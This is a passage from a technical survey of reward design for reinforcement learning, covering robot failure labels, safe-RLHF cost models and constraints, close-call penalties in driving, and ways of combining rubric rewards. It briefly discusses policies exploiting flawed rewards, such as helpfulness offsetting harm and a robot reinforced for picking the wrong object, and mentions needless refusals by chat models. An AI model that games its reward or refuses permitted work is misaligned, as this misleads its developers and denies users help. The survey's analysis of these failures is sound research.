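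Timeouts are harder to rank because a program that hits the limit may be correct but slow, or may never finish. *SLAI T-Rex-V2* leaves such programs out of the group's average and gives them no reward or penalty, along with answers that were cut off and models too large for the solver. These exclusions raised pass@1 from 34.4% to 35.9%. Excluding timeouts makes sense when a good solution to a large problem can take minutes, but the reward then does nothing to discourage programs from running past the limit.

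## Labelling robot failures

A test harness sorts a program's failures without extra work. Some simulators do the same for robots. In a real kitchen or warehouse, however, a person or a model has to judge each attempt, usually from video, and the most common label is pass or fail. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* that a label at the end of an attempt can't show whether an action moved the task forward, changed nothing or undid earlier progress.

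### One task under four labelling schemes

Three richer schemes appeared in 2026. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, January 2026) scored the final state of each attempt from 1 to 5. A 1 means nothing relevant to the task changed, a 4 that one minor requirement is missing, and a 5 that the robot met every requirement. Most public robot videos show successes, so the researchers created failures by cutting those videos short or changing their instructions. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes a partial failure if the instruction is changed to putting the pepper on a shelf, and a complete failure if it is changed to cleaning the pot.

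*ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, March 2026) introduced a reward model that scores every frame. In an expert demonstration, the progress label rises steadily from 0 to 1. Most failed attempts have no progress labels, so Robometer learns from them by predicting which is better in a pair containing a failure and a success at the same task. It also trains on successful videos played partly backwards, with a progress label that falls. *The Right Kind of Wrong* (2026) fine-tunes Robometer on labelled failures, applying the label only to the last frame.

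*RoboFailAtlas* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, November 2026) labels individual failure events, each with a time and a type. The table applies all four schemes to a robot that is meant to put a cup on a shelf.

| What happens | Pass/fail | RoboReward | Robometer | RoboFailAtlas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The gripper misses the cup | 0 | 1 | Worse than a success | Contact not established |
| The cup slips out and lands back on the table | 0 | 1 or 2 | Worse than a success | Grasp slip or loss |
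| The cup ends up on the wrong shelf | 0 | 3 | Worse than a success | Wrong target |
| The cup reaches the right shelf after three tries | 1 | 5 | Progress rises to 1 | Success, tagged as suboptimal |

RoboReward's scale rates failures by how close the final state is to the goal, so it can still give a missed grasp and a drop the same score. Only the event labels distinguish all four cases.

### Five levels against two

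Lee and colleagues compared types of reward on three simulated tasks. They trained one reward model to predict pass or fail from video and two others to predict progress, one on a continuous scale and one in five levels. Policies trained with either progress model did nearly as well as policies trained with the simulator's own reward, while those trained with the pass/fail model did clearly worse.

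But the simulator's own reward was also pass/fail. The binary label worked well when it was accurate, and the problems arose when a model had to predict it, plausibly because confusing two neighbouring levels out of five changes the reward only slightly, while confusing pass with fail reverses it.

The researchers then trained a real robot arm on two tasks, with 20 test attempts for each figure.

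| Reward | Move a toy monkey | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 5% | 10% |
| Pass/fail from a person | 75% | 90% |
| 1 to 5 from RoboReward | 50% | 80% |
| 1 to 5 from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

The person's binary labels gave the best results, although their lead over RoboReward could be due to chance. The gap between the two models was much larger, which shows that five levels are of little use if the scores are often wrong.

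Training on the manufactured failures reduced the average error on RoboReward's benchmark from 1.45 levels to 0.85. It made almost no difference on the part of the benchmark with naturally occurring failures (0.80 without and 0.81 with). Lee and colleagues conclude that manufactured failures help a model handle more robots and scenes. That may be right, but the same process produced the failures in the rest of the benchmark, so the test partly measures how well a model recognises failures like those it trained on.

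### Using failures that nobody graded

Robometer's comparisons use failed attempts without anyone needing to grade them. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues measured the benefit on new videos from three institutions. The ranking score in this table measures how well the model orders failed, partly successful and fully successful attempts. It is 1 if the model puts every pair in the right order and −1 if it gets every pair wrong.

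| Training | Ranking score | Gap between successes and failures |
|---|---|---|
| Progress labels only | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Plus comparisons, without real failures | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| Plus comparisons with real failures | 0.64 | 0.32 |

Each comparison is a binary label, so the gain came from more varied examples rather than a finer scale.

In one example, a robot drops a marker on the way to a pen holder. Robometer's progress estimate falls sharply, while RoboReward's stays high. When the two models supplied the reward for training a real robot arm, success at a one-stage task rose from 20% to 85% with Robometer and to 55% with RoboReward. RoboReward often gave its top score when the robot picked up the wrong object. Since that score also ended the attempt, training reinforced the mistake.

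### Which failures reward models detect

*Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found weaknesses in both models in a broader test. It tested 27 evaluators, including specialised reward models and general-purpose AI models, on 1,117 videos of real robots. Its labels track how much of the task is complete at each moment, which makes it possible to check whether a model's score fell when the robot lost progress. Of the 1,702 losses of progress in the data, about half came at the end of a failed attempt, 704 followed a dropped object or a failed release, and 54 followed a placement at the wrong destination.

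Drops were much easier to detect than wrong placements. When seven general-purpose models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google scored whole videos, they detected 12–39% of the falls after a drop or failed release, but only 0–6% of those after a wrong placement. When the same models compared pairs of frames, they detected 4–35% of the wrong placements, but they predicted falls almost as often at other moments. Robometer detected roughly a third of the wrong placements, well above its usual rate of predicting a fall, and no specialised model detected more than half. With only 54 cases, the rates are uncertain, but every general-purpose model showed the same pattern.

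When a robot puts a cup on the wrong shelf, the job looks finished until someone checks the instruction, so the failure is harder to notice than a dropped cup. It may also do more harm. A hospital robot that drops a box of pills causes a delay, but one that puts the box in the wrong patient's tray could cause an overdose.

RoboReward's score stayed the same at 73% of the moments when true progress changed, and it detected only about 4% of falls. But it was among the best models at identifying good attempts. Of the 10% of attempts it scored highest, 93% were complete, compared with 47% of attempts overall. So a coarse final score can be enough to choose which videos to train on, even if it can't be used to detect when an attempt is going wrong.

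A popular test of progress models does not reveal this weakness because it checks only whether scores rise during a successful video. RoboReward scores 0.81 out of 1 on this test, but a model that ignored the video and raised its score with elapsed time would score 1. None of the 27 evaluators could answer "I don't know" when the camera had missed the decisive moment.

### A label for each failure event

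RoboFailAtlas contains 124,354 attempts at 85 tasks, of which 85,969 failed. The attempts come from a robot policy called π0.5 acting autonomously, so the failures are ones a policy really produces. A subset of 29,500 attempts at 50 simulated tasks has detailed event labels.

Each event can have one or more of 36 failure types, which cover misread instructions, physical mistakes such as a lost grip, steps in the wrong order, and broken rules such as a prohibited collision. A separate set of 15 outcomes records which condition remained unmet, for example that the cup isn't in the right position. One of three recovery states records whether the robot fixed the problem, tried and failed, or hadn't fixed it by the time of the check.

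Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash drafted the labels, and people corrected the ones that automatic checks flagged. Two people independently reviewed a sample, and their agreement was 92.5%. Agreement between Gemini's labels and the final human version was 82.2%. Under that measure, two versions match fully when neither lists a failure, so successful attempts are easy to match. If 30% of the sample were successes, as in the dataset, and all of them matched, agreement on the failed attempts would be about 75%.

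Zhao and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model to predict these labels along with progress and final success. Progress, A, is the share of steps completed in each phase of a task, averaged across the phases. Suppose handing over a block has four phases, and the robot has finished two and half the steps of the third. Then A is (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0)/4 = 0.625. If the robot drops the block, the steps that the drop undoes no longer count, and A falls.

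The policy acts in bursts of 50 small movements. After burst k, its reward is

reward = A_k − A_(k−1) + d·T − p_type − d·p_outcome

where T is the predicted probability of success, and d is 1 at the end of the attempt and 0 before. The penalty p_type is 0.025 times the model's confidence in a failure type, once that confidence has been at least 0.8 for two bursts in a row. Each type counts only once per attempt, and these penalties can't add up to more than 0.10. The penalty p_outcome is at most 0.05 and applies only if the attempt probably failed.

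Ignoring discounting, a perfect attempt earns 1 for progress and 1 for success, a total of 2. If the robot drops the cup, picks it up again and succeeds, a confidence of 0.9 in the drop lowers the total to 1.98. An attempt that reaches 0.75 progress but ends on the wrong shelf earns about 0.68.

### Results on five tasks

Zhao and colleagues trained π0.5 on five simulated tasks with PPO, a reinforcement-learning method that uses a second network to predict future reward. They tested each policy in 100 scenes per task.

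| Reward | Average success |
|---|---|
| None (before this training) | 38.0% |
| Success model trained on 118,354 attempts | 38.6% |
| Progress and success | 40.0% |
| Simulator's pass/fail result | 40.8% |
| Progress, success and failure penalties | 50.6% |

The success model in the second row trained on about five times as many attempts as the models in the third and last rows and predicted success very accurately, but its policy barely improved. In this experiment, then, more binary labels did not make up for the lack of failure penalties. Better progress estimates don't explain the gain, since the model with failure labels estimated progress slightly less accurately than the one without them.

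But the result doesn't show that distinguishing types of failure helps. A prohibited collision, which a developer might want to treat as a safety cost, has the same penalty scale (0.025) as a missed grasp or a wrong target. The type matters only because each type counts once, so three drops incur the same penalty as one, while a drop and a wrong target incur twice as much. Otherwise, the penalty depends on whether and when the model detects a failure.

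The comparison lacks a policy trained with a single penalty for any detected failure. If such a policy also succeeded about 50% of the time, the gain would come from locating failures. Naming their types might still help indirectly by making the detector more accurate, as it did in some of Pala and colleagues' tests on mathematical reasoning.

The size of the gain is also uncertain, because each reward had only one training run. About four fifths of the improvement over the simulator's reward came from two tasks, pressing a stapler and adjusting a bottle, where success rose by 15 and 24 points. Under the full reward, the policies for these tasks also trained the longest, for 50 and 100 rounds, compared with 20 for each of the others. The paper lists training lengths only for the full reward, so it's unclear whether the other policies trained for as long.

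The results also don't show whether the more serious failures became rarer, because the final test counted only successes. The new policy still failed in about half of the scenes, and collisions could have made up a larger share of those failures than before. Zhao and colleagues already had a model that labels failure types, so they could have used it to count each type before and after training.

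### Locating setbacks without naming them

*Event2Reward* (Nie, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence that marking where a failure happens is enough. Its labels mark when progress stalls, falls or recovers, but not what kind of mistake caused the change. Dropping a cup counts as a fall in progress, but missing a grasp doesn't, because the robot had no progress to lose.

These labels don't require anyone to decide how much progress a drop destroys. The model only has to score the moment after the drop below the moments before it and after the recovery:

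loss = [max(0, p_drop − min(p_before, p_recovered) + m)]²

Each p is a predicted progress score, and m is the smallest acceptable gap. Suppose the scores are 0.60 before the drop and 0.65 after the recovery, and m is 0.10. The loss is zero if the score after the drop is 0.50 or less. If the model wrongly scores that moment 0.70, the loss is 0.04, and training lowers the score.

This table shows average success after 30 minutes of training on real robots, with three tasks in each column. Both learned rewards supplemented the pass/fail reward.

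| Reward | Precise insertion | Moving objects |
|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail only | 23.3% | 66.7% |
| With Robometer | 37.8% | 81.7% |
| With Event2Reward | 60.0% | 90.0% |

Event2Reward and Robometer differ in their base models and training data as well as their labels. In a more controlled simulation with the same base model, Nie and colleagues found that comparing moments within an attempt improved policies more than comparing whole attempts. They didn't test named failures, so naming failures might help further, but much of the benefit is available without it.

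Failure labels can also guide the choice of training examples. Zhao and colleagues found the actions that π0.5 most often got wrong and gave it more expert demonstrations of those actions. Average success on the same five tasks rose from 38.0% to 46.2%, compared with 39.6% for randomly selected demonstrations. On two real-robot tasks, success was 7 points higher with demonstrations that started from a failure, such as a dropped block, than with the same amount of ordinary demonstrations. Neither method needs a numerical penalty for each kind of failure.

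### Failures inside successful attempts

Event labels can also reveal problems in attempts that a binary label marks as successes. In RoboFailAtlas, 379 of the 8,988 successful attempts with event labels contained a failure event, and some of these attempts may have nearly failed.

Recovery labels help to judge how much such an event matters. If a robot drops a sponge and picks it up, it loses a few seconds, but a dropped glass may be broken even if the robot then puts it in the right place. Zhao and colleagues' model predicts the recovery state less accurately than the failure type (scoring 0.76 and 0.94 out of 1), and their reward doesn't use the recovery state. A recovered drop therefore gets the same type penalty as an unrecovered one, although the robot regains the lost progress.

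Their reward also ignores the "suboptimal" tag, which covers successes with retries, unnecessary movement or waiting. An attempt counts as a time-limit failure only if the task sets an explicit limit. For its comparisons, Robometer reduces every video to eight frames so that the model can't use duration as a shortcut for quality.

A slow success can be worth less than a fast one during training, even with a binary label. Most robot training multiplies a reward by a discount factor, γ, for every step before it arrives. With γ at 0.99, a success after 100 steps is worth 0.37 and a success after 200 steps is worth 0.13.

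But developers often choose γ for other reasons. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues tried 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99 in one experiment and reported the best-performing policy for each reward. Taking 20 extra steps reduces the value of a success by 18% when γ is 0.99 and by 88% when it is 0.90. If a developer knows how much to penalize a delay, it is more accurate to time each attempt and subtract that penalty, which doesn't require a human label.

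## Keeping unsafe behaviour apart from poor performance

A developer can penalise danger in the same way as delay, by giving unsafe outputs a low reward. But the policy can then offset the penalty with reward for other qualities. If an answer gains 11 points for being thorough and loses 5 for being dangerous, it scores 6, and training favours it over a refusal that scores 0. The developer can instead score harm separately and set a limit on it.

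### Two sets of labels and a limit

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had labellers judge the helpfulness and harmlessness of chatbot responses separately, because people who must give one verdict get confused when the two conflict. They trained a reward model, R, on the helpfulness labels and a cost model, C, on the harmlessness labels. They then trained the chatbot to maximise average R while keeping average C at or below 0.

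The cost model's loss for one pair of answers is

loss = −ln σ(C_more − C_less) − ln σ(s_more · C_more) − ln σ(s_less · C_less)

where "more" and "less" refer to the more and less harmful answer, and s is +1 for an answer marked harmful and −1 for one marked harmless. The first term is the usual Bradley–Terry loss. The other two supply the zero point that comparisons lack, by pushing harmful answers above 0 and harmless ones below it.

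To enforce the limit, the algorithm trains the policy on R − λC and adjusts λ during training, raising it while the average cost is above 0. Suppose a dangerous answer has a reward of 11 and a cost of 5, and a refusal has 0 for both. With λ at 1, the dangerous answer scores 6, which is higher than the refusal's 0. With λ at 3, it scores −4, which is lower. The developer chooses how much harm to tolerate, and the algorithm finds the λ needed to stay within that limit. Human evaluators found Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model, both more helpful and less harmful after three rounds of this training.

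### Severity levels

The label "harmful" covers everything from an insult to a bomb recipe. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) labels 265,000 question-answer pairs using three levels of severity.

| Level | Typical harm | What recovery takes |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Short-term and slight, to individuals | No outside help |
| Moderate | Usually illegal; severe for individuals or limited for groups | Professionals or government |
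| Severe | Widespread and lasting, often to groups | National or international resources |

By these definitions, recommending a lethal dose to one patient would probably count as moderate. That may suit a government ranking threats to the public, but the developer of a medical chatbot would need different levels.

The cost model also doesn't use the severity levels. Its loss depends only on the comparisons and on whether each answer was marked harmful. Ji and colleagues used the levels to train a classifier that screens conversations. It caught 94% of unsafe answers but labelled only 64% of the severe ones as severe and 47% of the minor ones as minor. The cost model still learned something about severity from the comparisons, since its scores rose as people's safety ratings fell.

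Ji and colleagues also compared separate labels with a single overall preference. The table shows how often each trained model beat its untrained version.

| Model | Helpfulness, single | Helpfulness, separate | Harmlessness, single | Harmlessness, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca1 | 81.4% | 87.3% | 86.1% | 86.5% |
| Alpaca2 | 84.3% | 87.4% | 88.6% | 94.0% |
| Alpaca3 | 82.5% | 87.8% | 86.8% | 92.5% |

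Models trained with separate labels did better in all six comparisons. But they were also trained with a limit on harm, while the single-label models had ordinary training, so either change could explain the gains. A run with separate labels and a fixed weight on harm instead of the limit would have separated the two effects.

### Why the order of harms isn't enough

Suppose one policy produces costs of 0, 0, 1 and 2 on four tasks, and another produces 0, 0, 1 and 50. Both sets have the same order, but they average 0.75 and 12.75, so only the first policy meets an average limit of 1. The earlier impossibility theorem for comparisons rests on this gap between order and average. A limit makes the gap more dangerous, because the second policy will be classified as safe if the cost model learns 2 in place of 50.

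Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, argue that this happens routinely. Safety costs tend to be heavy-tailed, with most small and a few enormous, because one accident often leads to others. A robot that has hit an obstacle, for example, is more likely to be in a hazardous position a moment later. Training a Bradley–Terry cost model does little to make it reproduce this tail. Once the model scores the worse of two attempts 5 points higher, the loss is only 0.007, so widening the gap to 50 would gain almost nothing. When Li and colleagues plotted the learned costs of 5,000 attempts at a navigation task, the distribution was roughly symmetric and its average was below the limit, while the true average was above it.

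Their remedy is a "dead zone", a range just above the limit that the costs of unsafe attempts should clear. The loss for an unsafe attempt changes from −ln σ(C) to

loss = −ln σ(C − δ)

where δ is the width of the zone. The loss for a safe attempt stays the same. If an unsafe attempt currently has a cost of 0.5, a dead zone of 1 raises the upward push on it from 0.38 to 0.62.

Li and colleagues prove that, with the same starting point and learning rate, every unsafe attempt has a higher learned cost with the dead zone than without it at every step of training. This is because the dead zone makes each update raise a given cost by more, and a cost that is higher after one step stays higher as long as the learning rate is below 4. More attempts therefore exceed any given positive cost, which the paper calls a heavier tail. The proof treats each attempt's cost as a number that changes independently,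 but in a real cost model all attempts share the same parameters, which are also trained on the comparisons.

They tested the method on six simulated robot tasks, with five runs each. The table shows the true average cost of the trained policies.

| Task | Limit | Trained on true costs | Plain Bradley–Terry | Dead zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal | 20 | 20.7 | 27.0 | 18.5 |
| Push a box | 35 | 36.2 | 41.9 | 34.9 |
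| Press a button | 40 | 38.3 | 50.8 | 37.5 |
| Run (HalfCheetah) | 5 | 4.8 | 5.6 | 4.7 |
| Run (Walker2d) | 5 | 4.9 | 4.9 | 4.6 |
| Run (Humanoid) | 5 | 5.0 | 5.9 | 4.9 |

With the dead zone, the average cost stayed within the limit on all six tasks, while with the plain model it exceeded the limit on five. The two cost models were about equally accurate on the three navigation tasks, so the difference in safety doesn't come from better ranking. The policies trained with the dead zone earned less reward than the plain ones on every task, and 22% less when pushing the box.

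### Severity or a safety margin?

Even with the dead zone, Li and colleagues' cost model can't learn how bad each failure is, because its labels only mark each attempt as safe or unsafe and rank the two attempts in each pair. If the worst collision became 25 times as costly, the labels would stay the same, and so would the learned costs.

The dead zone pushes all the unsafe cases further out. How far it pushes them depends only on δ and the current estimate, and the reasoning behind the theorem shows that it can raise an unsafe attempt's cost by at most δ. Suppose a cost model has learned 0, 0, 1 and 2 for the policy whose true costs are 0, 0, 1 and 50. A dead zone of 1 could turn these into 0, 0, 2 and 3, with an average of 1.25. The policy now fails the limit of 1, as it should, but so would the policy whose true costs are 0, 0, 1 and 2, which should pass.

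So the dead zone is closer to a safety margin, and it works when the margin happens to match the missing tail. Setting δ to 1 worked well on two navigation tasks, while 0.1 was too small and 2 made the policies too cautious. Li and colleagues could see this because the simulator reports the true costs, which were also used to generate the labels. During policy training, their method adjusts δ so that the predicted share of unsafe attempts matches the labelled share. This corrects how many attempts count as unsafe, but not the estimate of how bad they are.

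One result suggests that the dead zone does more than tighten the limit. When Li and colleagues kept the plain model and lowered its limit on the goal task, the policy became safer but struck a worse balance between reward and cost. This result comes from one task, however. A developer who knows that some failures are 1,000 times as bad as others would do better to put those numbers in the labels.

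### Must one of two harmless answers be worse?

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, object to training a cost model on comparisons. Even when both answers in a pair are harmless, the labeller has to call one more harmful, and enough of these comparisons might push that answer's cost above 0.

Their example has a very safe answer with a cost fixed at −0.9 and a second safe answer that always loses to it. If the second answer appears in twice as many comparisons as it has safety labels, its best-fitting cost is about +0.1, which counts as unsafe. They argue that this ratio occurs with as few as five answers, which form ten pairs but have only five labels.

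But in the loss that Dai and colleagues use, which Pandit and colleagues also print, every pair includes the safety labels of both its answers. The second answer therefore gets one label per comparison, and its best-fitting cost is −0.45, halfway between the first answer and 0. More generally, no safe answer can keep a cost above 0 if the labels are consistent and the model is flexible enough to fit them. If the safe answer with the highest cost were above 0, then in each of its pairs the comparison would push its cost up with a force of at most 0.5, while its safety label would push it down with a force of more than 0.5, so its cost would fall.

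The objection does apply to cost models that leave out the safety labels. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) train their cost model on comparisons alone, so its costs have no fixed zero point from which to set a limit.

Pandit and colleagues also have evidence that doesn't depend on their example. They scored 1,000 answers from Dai and colleagues' chatbot with both that project's cost model and their own, a classifier trained on 2,500 answers marked safe or unsafe.

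| Cost model | Marked safe | People agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons and safety labels | 94 | 86 |
| Safe/unsafe labels only | 786 | 714 |

The older model failed to mark as safe at least 628 answers that people considered safe. The comparisons may not be the cause, since Pandit and colleagues also found that the model reacts to alarming words. It gave a positive cost to a reply that refused to help and called the request "dangerous and unethical". Still, this is a good result for binary labels, and when the new model marked an answer safe, it was wrong about as rarely as the old one.

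Pandit and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier's scores, which run from 0 to 1, give little indication of severity, as with other safe/unsafe classifiers. A developer who wants to rank answers by severity could keep only the comparisons that include a harmful answer, since nobody needs to know which of two harmless answers is safer.

### Comparing rules instead of answers

Jiang and colleagues get an order of severity without comparing answers. They train a reward model on stricter and looser versions of the same safety rule. A language model writes these versions by splitting a category such as violence into finer kinds and sorting them by severity. The loosest rule forbids only the worst kind and each stricter rule forbids one more, so an answer that breaks the loosest rule must be among the worst. The reward model scores the same conversation under two of these rules, and training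 pushes the scores apart.

Adding these pairs raised the model's accuracy at ordering new pairs of the same type from 58.3% to 76.2%. On human comparisons from Dai and colleagues' data, accuracy rose from 66.1% to 76.6%. Jiang and colleagues also credit the severity pairs with most of the improvement in calibration, which is how close the model comes to being right 80% of the time when it gives a score of 0.8. Their figures support that on only one of three datasets. On the other two, most of the improvement came from varying which categories were forbidden.

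They then trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to follow five sets of safety rules. The reward was a safety score multiplied by a helpfulness score. These figures are averages over the five sets under one of their two training methods.

| Source of the safety score | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.90 | 3.61 |
| Jiang and colleagues' model | 0.81 | 4.80 |

Their model gave the best combined result on all five sets, but each time the policies trained with it were less safe than those trained with the ordinary Llama model. Jiang and colleagues attribute such gains to fewer needless refusals. That is plausible, but one would also expect this pattern from a reward that lets helpfulness make up for harm. If the extra violations were mild, the trade may be a good one, but the averages don't show whether they were.

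### When safe answers pay for unsafe ones

A limit on average cost lets very safe answers offset unsafe ones. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. If one answer has a cost of −10 and another has a cost of 5, the average is −2.5 and the policy meets a limit of 0, although half its answers are unsafe. Peng and colleagues started from a model whose average cost was below the limit even though nearly half its answers were unsafe. Further training under the average limit didn't make it safer.

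Their reply is to count only the harm:

objective = R − λ · max(C, 0)

The answer at −10 now contributes 0 instead of a credit, and the average becomes 2.5. The weight λ grows with every unsafe answer, up to a cap, and never falls.

| Starting model and training | Safe by the cost model | Safe by GPT-4 | Change in helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, before | 44.0% | 23.7% | |
| Limit on average cost | 90.6% | 51.2% | −0.71 |
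| Penalty on each unsafe answer | 96.1% | 72.0% | +1.01 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, before | 41.6% | 22.0% | |
| Limit on average cost | 76.7% | 45.9% | −1.20 |
| Penalty on each unsafe answer | 91.5% | 68.6% | +0.16 |

The GPT-4 column is better evidence than the cost model's scores, because the cost model was also used to train the policies. The Llama rows are the fairer comparison, because Peng and colleagues trained both versions themselves. For Alpaca, the version with the average limit was the model Dai and colleagues had published. The gain is more than 20 points in both cases, but GPT-4 still judged over a quarter of the best model's answers unsafe.

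It matters whether the cut-off at 0 comes before or after the averaging. Pandit and colleagues also penalise only violations, but they average the costs first. Their costs can't be negative, which caps how much a safe answer can offset an unsafe one. But with a limit of 0.5, an answer that scores 0.05 can still offset one that scores 0.9.

Peng and colleagues' penalty also depends on the cost model scoring severity correctly. If a lethal dose scores 5 and an insult scores 1, the policy can offset one lethal dose by avoiding five insults.

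Chittepu and colleagues keep the average but require more certainty about it. After training, they estimate the average cost on held-out prompts and add a margin for sampling error. If the total is above the limit, the algorithm returns no model. With an average cost of −0.2, a standard deviation of 5 and 1,000 test answers, a 95% margin is about 0.26. The total is then about 0.06, so the model would fail a limit of 0.

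This protects against an unlucky sample of ordinary costs, but much less against rare, extreme ones. A disaster that happens once in 5,000 answers has an 82% chance of being absent from a sample of 1,000, in which case it affects neither the average nor the margin. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), a later method called RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of the average. That fixes the formula's reliance on the average, but finding rare disasters still requires the deliberate search described earlier.

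### Charging for close calls

Everything so far assumes harm happened or an answer was harmful. A pass/fail label counts close calls as successes, but they need a penalty before anything goes wrong.

*CorrectionPlanner* (2026), a study of self-driving cars, sets the reward to the car's progress along the route if there is no collision and −1 if there is. A car that finishes the route after missing a cyclist by a centimetre therefore gets the same reward as one that gave the cyclist plenty of room. The paper leaves out other signals on the grounds that too many of them complicate training. It also trains a separate model to predict collisions several steps ahead, because by the last step it may be too late to brake. That model can steer the car away from a likely crash, but it doesn't change the reward.

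The simplest fix is a safety buffer. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a moderate penalty whenever a pedestrian comes within a set distance of the car. In Li and colleagues' driving tests, getting too close to another vehicle similarly added to the cost, as did speeding and leaving the road. With the dead zone, average costs were 0.07 and 0.08 on the two tasks, below the limit of 0.1.

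A fixed distance is a crude measure of danger, however. A car 10 metres from an obstacle can stop easily at 5 metres per second, when hard braking takes under 2 metres. At 20 metres per second it needs about 25 metres and will hit the obstacle unless it can steer around it. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) bases its cost on reachability analysis, which determines whether a car in a given position and at a given speed can still avoid a collision. The method learns a set of safe states, uses it to assign a cost between 0 and 1 to every moment of driving, and limits the expected total. Entering a dangerous state therefore adds to the total even if the car gets out again.

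The developer still has to decide how much worse a crash is than a close call. Suppose the developer assigns a cost of 1 to a crash and 0.1 to each step of mild tailgating. Ignoring discounting, 20 steps of tailgating then have the same total cost as two crashes. A policy under a limit on total cost might therefore take a small risk of a crash to avoid a long stretch of tailgating.

Warnings of danger can partly replace crash labels. In one experiment, *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) removed the collision penalty and relied on a vision-language model's judgments of how risky each scene looked. Over three runs, the resulting policy had the lowest rate of extreme collisions among the methods compared, although two others drove as far or farther.

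## Combining separate signals into one reward

A limit on harm keeps one signal separate from the rest, but most training methods still need a single number for each output. A developer who has labelled correctness, speed and danger separately must combine the labels, and outputs that fail in different ways can again receive the same score.

### Weighted sums and gates

Developers often collect many labels for an answer with a rubric, a list of criteria that a judge, usually a language model, marks one at a time. The reward is most often a weighted sum, which adds the weights of the criteria the answer meets and divides by the total weight. The main alternative is a gate, which removes or caps the reward when the answer fails an essential criterion.

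Suppose a medical rubric has ten criteria, and one of them is that the answer contains no dangerous dose. Answer A recommends a lethal dose but meets the other nine criteria. Answer B is safe but meets only five of the other nine.

| Rule | A (nine met, lethal dose) | B (six met, safe) |
|---|---|---|
| Sum, equal weights | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Sum, safety counts three times | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Sum, safety counts five times | 0.64 | 0.71 |
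| Gate on safety | 0 | 0.60 |

B wins under a weighted sum only if safety has more than four times the weight of an ordinary criterion. Safety must have more weight than the other nine criteria combined to guarantee that no other merits can make up for a lethal dose.

A gate gives the same guarantee without anyone choosing a weight, but it also merges failures. An answer whose only fault is a lethal dose gets the same 0 as one with a lethal dose and nine other faults. If every attempt in a group fails the gate, every advantage is 0. The developer could instead subtract 1 from the reward of any answer that fails. The answer with one fault would then score −0.10 and the answer with ten would score −1, both below any safe answer. But in a group where every answer is lethal, training would reinforce the best of them.

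### Merging during normalisation

Group-relative training can treat different failures alike even when the summed reward distinguishes them. Two attempts with total rewards of 0 and 1 get advantages of −1 and +1, and so do two attempts with totals of 0 and 2, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference in scale. So when the other attempt scores 0, an attempt that is both correct and safe is reinforced no more strongly than one that is only correct.

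*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) normalises each reward separately within the group, adds the results, and then rescales the sums across the whole batch. The table shows the advantages before that rescaling, with 1 point for a right answer and 1 for a safe one.

| First attempt | Second attempt | Add, then normalise | Normalise, then add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, unsafe | Right, unsafe | −1, +1 | −1, +1 |
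| Wrong, unsafe | Right, safe | −1, +1 | −2, +2 |
| Right, unsafe | Wrong, safe | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

In the last row, opposite faults still cancel. The same happens when three attempts score 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the other. The two sets of advantages are exact opposites, so they add up to zero, although Liu and colleagues suggest that their method can distinguish these attempts. The policy can learn which fault is worse only if the two rewards have unequal weights.

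Normalising each reward separately cancels the size of its penalty, as normalisation does with a single pass/fail reward, so the developer has to apply the weight to the normalised advantage, as Liu and colleagues do. *Decomposer* (2026), which trains a model to turn music into programs, warns that if the rewards are added before normalisation, the one with the widest spread can dominate the total, even if the others have substantial weight.

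Liu and colleagues first tested the method on models learning to call software tools, with five runs for each result. For a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, average accuracy rose from 30.2% to 32.8%, and the share of calls in the right format rose from 76.3% to 80.7%. A 3-billion-parameter model gained 1.7 points in accuracy and 0.6 points in format. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation would also keep a total of 1 distinct from a total of 2, but models trained that way scored 0% on format.

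In mathematics, one reward was for a right answer and the other for staying within 4,000 tokens. These are accuracies on the AIME competition.

| Model | Before training | Add, then normalise | Normalise, then add |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% |

Separate normalisation did better each time and produced fewer overlong answers. But the exam has only 30 problems, so a three-point gap is about one problem. Both methods left the models less accurate than before training, because brevity is easier to learn than mathematics and the two rewards conflict.

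Reducing the weight on brevity to three quarters or a half made little difference to how many answers were too long. Giving the brevity reward only for correct answers worked better. This raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, above its starting point, but it also raised the share of answers over the length limit from 0.2% to 12.3%.

### Do gates improve the policy?

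Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, use a stricter gate to train a model that answers questions about images. Each criterion is either essential or additional and gets a score from 0 to 1. The reward is the weighted sum of the scores, but it becomes 0 if

- any essential criterion scores below 0.5, or
- two or more essential criteria score at least 0.5 but less than 1.

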